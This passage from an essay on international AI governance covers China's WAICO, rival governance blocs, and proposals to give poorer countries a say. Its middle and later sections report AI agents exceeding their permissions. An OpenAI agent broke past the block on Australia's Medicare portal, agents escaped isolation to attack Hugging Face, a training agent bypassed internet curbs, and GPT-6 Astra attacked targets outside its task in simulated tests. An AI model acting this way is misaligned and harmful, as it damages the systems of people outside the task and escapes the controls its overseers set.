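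Export controls have a more direct effect, since a company that can't buy advanced chips must use slower ones or rent computing power abroad. Someone could support the controls for security reasons and still admit that they make AI more expensive for some countries. China's criticism of the controls also serves its own interests, since it has the most to gain from their removal.

### Development as a way to win markets

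Critics make a similar charge against China. They think its promise of development helps it win customers and UN votes, but may leave the countries that accept dependent on it. The CEIAS collection describes several ways this could happen.

Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 worries most about norms, and expects China to use WAICO to make state control of information seem normal. An organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards can gradually change what governments regard as good practice, and its members can then promote the same ideas elsewhere. Regulators sent to Shanghai for training might return with useful skills, but also with a plan for monitoring their government's critics.

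Blablová describes WAICO as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks Chinese standards are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's formal rules. WAICO could also give China a group of countries that support its positions at the UN.

The economist Alicia García Herrero argues that by publishing the weights of increasingly capable models, Chinese companies attract users who care most about price and access, and make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. But she adds that the Chinese companies may struggle to make a profit because anyone can use the models for free.

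Free models also limit dependence, because the developer can't take back a model that a hospital has downloaded. The hospital becomes much more dependent if it rents the model from a Chinese cloud company, keeps its patients' records there and relies on Chinese engineers to maintain the system. The same would be true with an American company, so the contract matters more than where the model was made. But a hospital with no computers of its own may have little choice but to rent.

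### What members have received

WAICO is too new to have done much good or harm. Most of the available help comes directly from China, and countries don't have to be members to get it.

| Resource | What is on offer | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places over five years | Developing countries |
| Models | Chinese open-weight models | Anyone |
| Computing power | One of eight areas in a Chinese action plan on AI cooperation | Not specified |
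| Finance | WAICO's future budget, partly from members' own contributions | Up to the Council |
| Other help | A planned AI weather-warning system, a matching service and examples of AI projects from more than 20 countries | Varies |

The training pledge is the easiest to judge. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised the 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year. Split equally, that would be about 27 a year for each of the 37 members other than China, or fewer than eight for each of 130 developing countries.

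India's national AI programme alone aims to award roughly 13,500 fellowships. But 27 trained officials a year would be a lot for Lesotho, which has about two million people. The value of the training also depends on its content, since a week of seminars about Chinese products would be much less useful than six months learning to evaluate models.

Chatham House says China plans to provide the training places through cooperation centres in other forums, including ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian countries), the African Union and BRICS. A country in one of these groups could benefit without joining WAICO. This counts against the fear that China is using training to force countries to join, but it also makes the advantage of joining less clear.

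The evidence so far doesn't settle whether China's path is more inclusive or creates dependence. The open-weight models are a real benefit, but Chinese companies were releasing them before WAICO existed. WAICO can't have made anyone dependent yet, because it hasn't started work. But China has already gained diplomatically, since dozens of governments signed the WAICO agreement and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony before the organization had trained any officials.

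While China still wants more countries to join, members could make dependence less likely by asking the Council to publish every donation, to require suppliers on the matching service to let customers move their data, and to include developers from several countries. Winning these terms would make WAICO look more like an organisation that belongs to all its members.

### A choice of blocs

Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute thinks the competition itself is part of the problem. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), he describes four approaches to AI governance on offer in July 2026:

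- the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to every country;
- WAICO, in which China uses the language of inclusion;
- Pax Silica, in which access depends on political alignment with the United States;
- a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body based in the United States and funded by the industry that would vet frontier models before they reached the American market.

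Schoemaker thinks Pax Silica and the Hassabis proposal broadly fit together, which would reduce the four to three. He argues that governments with few resources are being offered a "menu of blocs", as if choosing a patron were the only decision left to them. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but most poorer countries have nothing comparable.

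The Hassabis proposal shows why this matters to people who put catastrophic risk first. Vetting models before release could reduce a danger to everyone, but if the vetting body answered to Washington, people in Kenya would have no say in how much risk it accepted. They might also get no protection from a model released only outside the United States.

Schoemaker is right that bargaining power is unequal, but so far some countries have been able to join more than one bloc. Kazakhstan signed WAICO's agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, and India belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Small countries may be able to do the same, at least until a supplier makes them choose. If the United States made access to its chips conditional on leaving WAICO, for instance, a government would face the choice that Schoemaker describes.

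He proposes instead that countries pool their resources regionally. Several neighbours might share a computing centre, negotiate one contract with a cloud company and employ a joint team to test models in their languages. They could buy chips from America and adapt models from China. A supplier that threatened to leave would risk losing several customers at once.

If countries in a region pooled their computing resources, the largest might dominate the group, and each would want the computing centre in its own capital. The region could bargain for better terms on chips, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers. The centre would also need funding, and the $160,000 in recent grants to East African start-ups would buy only about six of Nvidia's H100 chips.

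## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the countries they reached

A shared computing centre would give a region some bargaining power, but it would not protect the region from accidents at companies abroad. In 2026, AI agents from American companies entered computer systems without permission, including some belonging to the Australian government.

Both sides can rightly cite what happened in Australia. People who put catastrophic risk first can point to a failure of control that crossed a border, and those who put development first can point to the government's dependence on a foreign company to tell it what had happened. It is harder to say how far the incidents support either side's wider argument.

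### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a website where researchers look up statistics. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare website and retrieved non-public data there.

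The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still found the episode unacceptable, because the agent had got round the portal's block.

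It took 92 days for the news to reach Albanese's office.

| Period (Australian dates) | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach, or had only just done so |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI had emailed the agency that runs Medicare, but the prime minister's office did not know |

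OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, Services Australia, saw the email a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia has had an AI Safety Institute since early 2026, but the institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, after a minister's adviser texted to ask whether anyone had contacted it.

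The tabled documents show that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its own records, although El Cronista's *UN* credits independent researchers with the discovery. Who found it matters because Australia had no other source. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

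Kwon opened with an apology, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declined to appear. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents.

The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans an AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting rule, and it has already become faster at reporting incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

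A 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's new AI law would have brought the Medicare warning forward by 26 days if it had started on 12 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Shortening that period would take better monitoring inside OpenAI, which Australia has much less control over. Kwon said the company now monitors its training models in real time.

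### Hugging Face and the wider count

The best-known incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, even though OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that the attack went on for days and that nobody knew about it until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

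According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went astray and together got into hundreds of business and government systems in Australia and the United States during the year. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website.

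India may also belong on the list. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, referred to claims that agents had reached sensitive systems at Indian organisations without the organisations noticing. This allegation comes from a conference speech and is much weaker evidence than the Australian documents.

### A warning without a catastrophe

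The incidents suggest that frontier safety also matters to countries where no company builds frontier models. Australia has no frontier developer, and the agent was not on sale there. The breach happened before any customer used the model, so slow adoption would not have prevented it.

Australia has a cyber security centre that works around the clock, an intelligence agency that could call OpenAI, and a market that American companies want. A ministry in Malawi may have none of these to rely on, and it could suffer the same kind of breach without ever finding out. The shortage of confirmed cases in poor countries is therefore weak evidence that they were spared.

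None of the incidents was a catastrophe. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds partly from the definitions of critical incidents in frontier AI laws. OpenAI says reviewing its past agent runs costs more than $500,000 a day. At $500,000 a day, the total would reach $1 billion in about five and a half years.

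Some safety experts treat the incidents as near misses. El Cronista reports that Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI attribute the lack of a major catastrophe to chance or to the agents' narrow goals. An agent that gets past a barrier to find medical statistics might also get past one that protects something important.

The Medicare breach also fits a less alarming explanation, that the agent got in because the website was badly protected. The portal was an outdated system with a weakness in its code, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". On this view, better protection would have stopped the agent. The minister responsible has asked for the data to move to a newer platform, which is ordinary public administration and would be worth doing even if AI did not exist.

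The incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their permissions and that their developers can take weeks to notice, but they provide little evidence of how often this would kill large numbers of people. A finance minister would need that figure to compare frontier safety with clinics or schools. Someone who already thought the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 should probably raise the estimate, but the Medicare documents don't show by how much.

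### Who decided what to do

Companies acted first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training. The pauses were a real sacrifice for companies in a race, but the companies themselves decide when to pause and when to resume.

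Employees had some influence. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reported that the post had 153 million views in 36 hours. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, though he may have been planning it anyway.

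The commercial pressure remains. Anthropic's shares closed 17% higher when they began trading in November, and the company was briefly worth about $2 trillion, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*. Shareholders who paid that price presumably expect growth, and a long pause would disappoint them.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

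The United States and China had agreed four days earlier to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. They were already discussing a narrower problem, how to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the two countries would establish a protocol for this, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).

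Before the two presidents met, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, urged both powers to agree on containment rules for self-improving models and on independent audits before release. An incident channel is a much smaller step, but it could still be useful if an agent from one country entered a power company's network in the other and somebody had to explain quickly that it was an accident.

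France convened a Security Council session on AI on 23 September. The speakers included Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* objects that, apart from the representatives of member countries, no speaker came from the Global South or civil society, and none was a woman. A speech by Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, would have answered all three objections.

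The IPS Journal essay also criticises the briefing for leaving out AI's effects on work, inequality and society. Some omissions are inevitable, because the Council deals with peace and security, and many members said it should not duplicate the work of other UN bodies. But the Council is one of the few places where governments can make binding decisions, so the subjects it leaves out tend to go to forums with less power.

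This table counts the governments that could change the outcome of each response. Attending a meeting is not enough.

| Response | Governments with a real say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 0 | Temporary halts to some training |
| White House accord | 1 | Voluntary controls and outside auditors |
| US–China talks | 2 | An incident channel and a dialogue |
| Security Council briefing | 15, of which 5 have a veto | A discussion |
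| Australian inquiry | 1 | An apology, faster reporting and a possible law |

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Somalia all had seats on the Council in 2026 and could speak and vote, so the Council is less exclusive than the list of invited speakers suggests. But the United States and China, where most of the affected companies are based, could each veto any binding rule.

Australia was not a party to the White House accord or the US–China talks, and it had no vote on the Council. It had more success on its own, when a parliamentary inquiry brought a senior OpenAI executive from San Francisco. A small country could hold a similar inquiry, but OpenAI might send only a lawyer, or nobody.

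In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global AI governance might become politically possible only in a crisis. The incidents of 2026 were apparently not serious enough. They led to more meetings and faster disclosure, but the broadest agreement they produced is between two governments.

More than 20 countries have joined Finland and Norway in proposing stronger measures: mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. The IPS Journal essay, by a former OECD chief of staff, argues that the agency should also study AI's impact on people. She suggests copying the OECD's anti-bribery convention, where members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so that a single government can't block a report. On frontier AI, this rule would matter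 most for the United States and China, which may be why neither is likely to accept it soon.

### A compact written in Mumbai

On 6 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face, the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group published *The Essential Convergence* (2026). It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would give more countries a role.

The compact would cover only the most severe dangers, of which the think tank lists four: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and irreversible loss of human control. There would be no global regulator, and countries would keep their own laws but share minimum safeguards, such as testing models before release, protecting the files that contain their parameters, and reporting serious incidents.

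ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) says that countries as different as the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa are already adopting complementary approaches to these risks. There is stronger evidence that they share concerns than that they share obligations. The examples in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article include a voluntary American testing scheme and a framework from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The article also says that India and many countries in the Global South care most about who gets access to frontier models.

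The compact's most original idea is "demand-side governance". Governments usually try to regulate AI where companies develop it, which leaves most countries without a role. The Strategic Foresight Group points out that countries can also set conditions on the AI they import. A government could refuse to buy a model without a safety certificate, or require a company to carry insurance before it sells an AI agent to a bank.

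At the launch in Geneva, participants from India, South Africa, the African Union and China discussed using procurement, market size and minerals to bargain with AI developers, according to ICT4Peace. This addresses poor countries' lack of influence better than most proposals do. But a government has only so much to bargain with. If it trades access to its minerals for stricter safety tests, it can't trade the same access for cheap computing power, so safety and development would compete in negotiations.

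Import rules would also have missed the Medicare breach. The agent was an internal system that nobody had sold to Australia, and it got in through a public website, so no certificate for products on the Australian market would have covered it. Required tests before release would not have helped either, because OpenAI says the breach happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model. A government would have to use its market power differently, by letting OpenAI sell in the country only if it reports breaches promptly and keeps its test agents off other people's systems.

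Small markets would need to combine to make that threat, though large ones could make it alone. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) recommends that middle powers pool their resources, and puts even the European Union's share of AI computing capacity at only about 5%. Members of such a group would still have to agree on what to ask for in return for market access.

### Arguments for a UN role

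In South Africa, Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* makes the case for the UN from an African point of view. Its author, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, argues that countries in the Global South mostly use frontier models without producing them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and automated decisions. He wants African governments to ask for:

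- mandatory reporting of serious incidents;
- compatible safety tests for frontier models, with independent evaluators who have proper access;
- money and training for regulators;
- a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories;
- emergency measures, such as suspending a system, that somebody has tested in advance.

These demands combine the two agendas fairly well. Training a regulator in Ghana helps with ordinary consumer protection as well as with a rogue agent, and mandatory reporting would cost Ghana very little. But Ohemeng-Boamah gives no figures for the disproportionate harm. Some of the national powers he recommends, such as export permissions and disclosure rules for large share offerings, also belong mainly to rich countries.

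He also asks for a global scientific assessment mechanism, which the UN has had since its panel began work this year. The panel can't inspect models, so independent evaluators with access to them would add a capability it lacks. A commentary from Liberia, allAfrica's *The World Needs a 'Global Ai Cop' Before It Is Too Late*, responds to the Hugging Face attack by calling for a global body. Support for international oversight of frontier AI extends beyond the countries that build it.

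In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in *TIME*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

Nuclear inspection and disease control suggest different kinds of institution. Nuclear inspectors check a limited number of sites for material that is hard to make, which resembles supervising a few frontier developers. Disease control depends on every country, including those with weak health services, noticing and reporting outbreaks. The Medicare breach looks more like an outbreak, because the damage appeared far from its source and the victim didn't know about it. If that comparison is right, helping poor countries detect incidents is part of frontier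 safety.

Robinson has also opposed defining the problem narrowly. After the 2024 Seoul summit, The Elders, the group of former leaders she chaired, published her view that companies and a few nations should not settle AI safety by voluntary agreement. In a joint statement with Bengio and others, The Elders said that AI safety must include social, political and economic effects. By November 2026 she wanted a pause, and complained that AI would make a few people very rich while putting the world at risk.

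### Dependence and defence

A reader who puts development first could draw a different lesson from Australia. OpenAI owned the agent, held the records of what it did and decided when to tell anyone. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible, but it means the people harmed by an American company's accident also pay to prevent the next one. Australia can afford this, but many countries would have to take the money from other projects, perhaps the same digital health records that development advocates want to build.

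AI could make this protection cheaper by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. But OpenAI has limited the full cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. If the testers are mostly in rich countries, a bank in New York could fix flaws that a bank in Lusaka running the same software doesn't know about. An attacker who learned about the fixes might look for the same flaws at the bank in Lusaka.

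At least two governments have arrangements for early access to frontier models so they can test them. Before Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute examined it with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and the United States has a voluntary 30-day scheme. Neither arrangement gives a hospital in Accra anything to defend itself with, although the hospital benefits if the tests lead to a safer model. OpenAI could make the distribution of its restricted tools easier to judge by publishing how many organisations in each country can use them.

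One objection is that wider access also increases the risk of misuse. In a hypothetical example where each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it to a criminal, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. The extra 150 might include the hospitals and electricity companies that most need help, but everyone else would bear the added risk.

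Honest users could also cause accidents. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the British institute found Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. A hospital that used such a model to check its own network might accidentally attack its software supplier, and would need skilled staff to notice in time.

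These dangers justify controlling access carefully, but not by nationality. Stephen Casper, one of the Belfer Center researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers and uses all the available safeguards can make it very secure against consistent misuse. He expects the worst attacks to involve open-weight models or badly protected closed ones. Giving an incident response team in Nairobi a monitored account on OpenAI's servers would therefore add much less danger than publishing a similar model for anyone to download.

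Another option is for OpenAI or a national institute to keep the tool but, with a poorer country's permission, use it to check that country's public systems and report the flaws privately. This would reduce the risk of misuse but leave the country dependent on a foreign company or government, which would hold a list of weaknesses in the country's systems.

Either way, someone has to fix what the tool finds. Services Australia needed penetration testers, overnight analysts and five days to confirm a single flaw, and it began by switching the portal off. A tax authority that collects most of a country's revenue through one website can't easily switch it off. It would need spare equipment and trained staff as well as access to the tool, so the regulator funding on Ohemeng-Boamah's list would also have to cover the people who run the systems.
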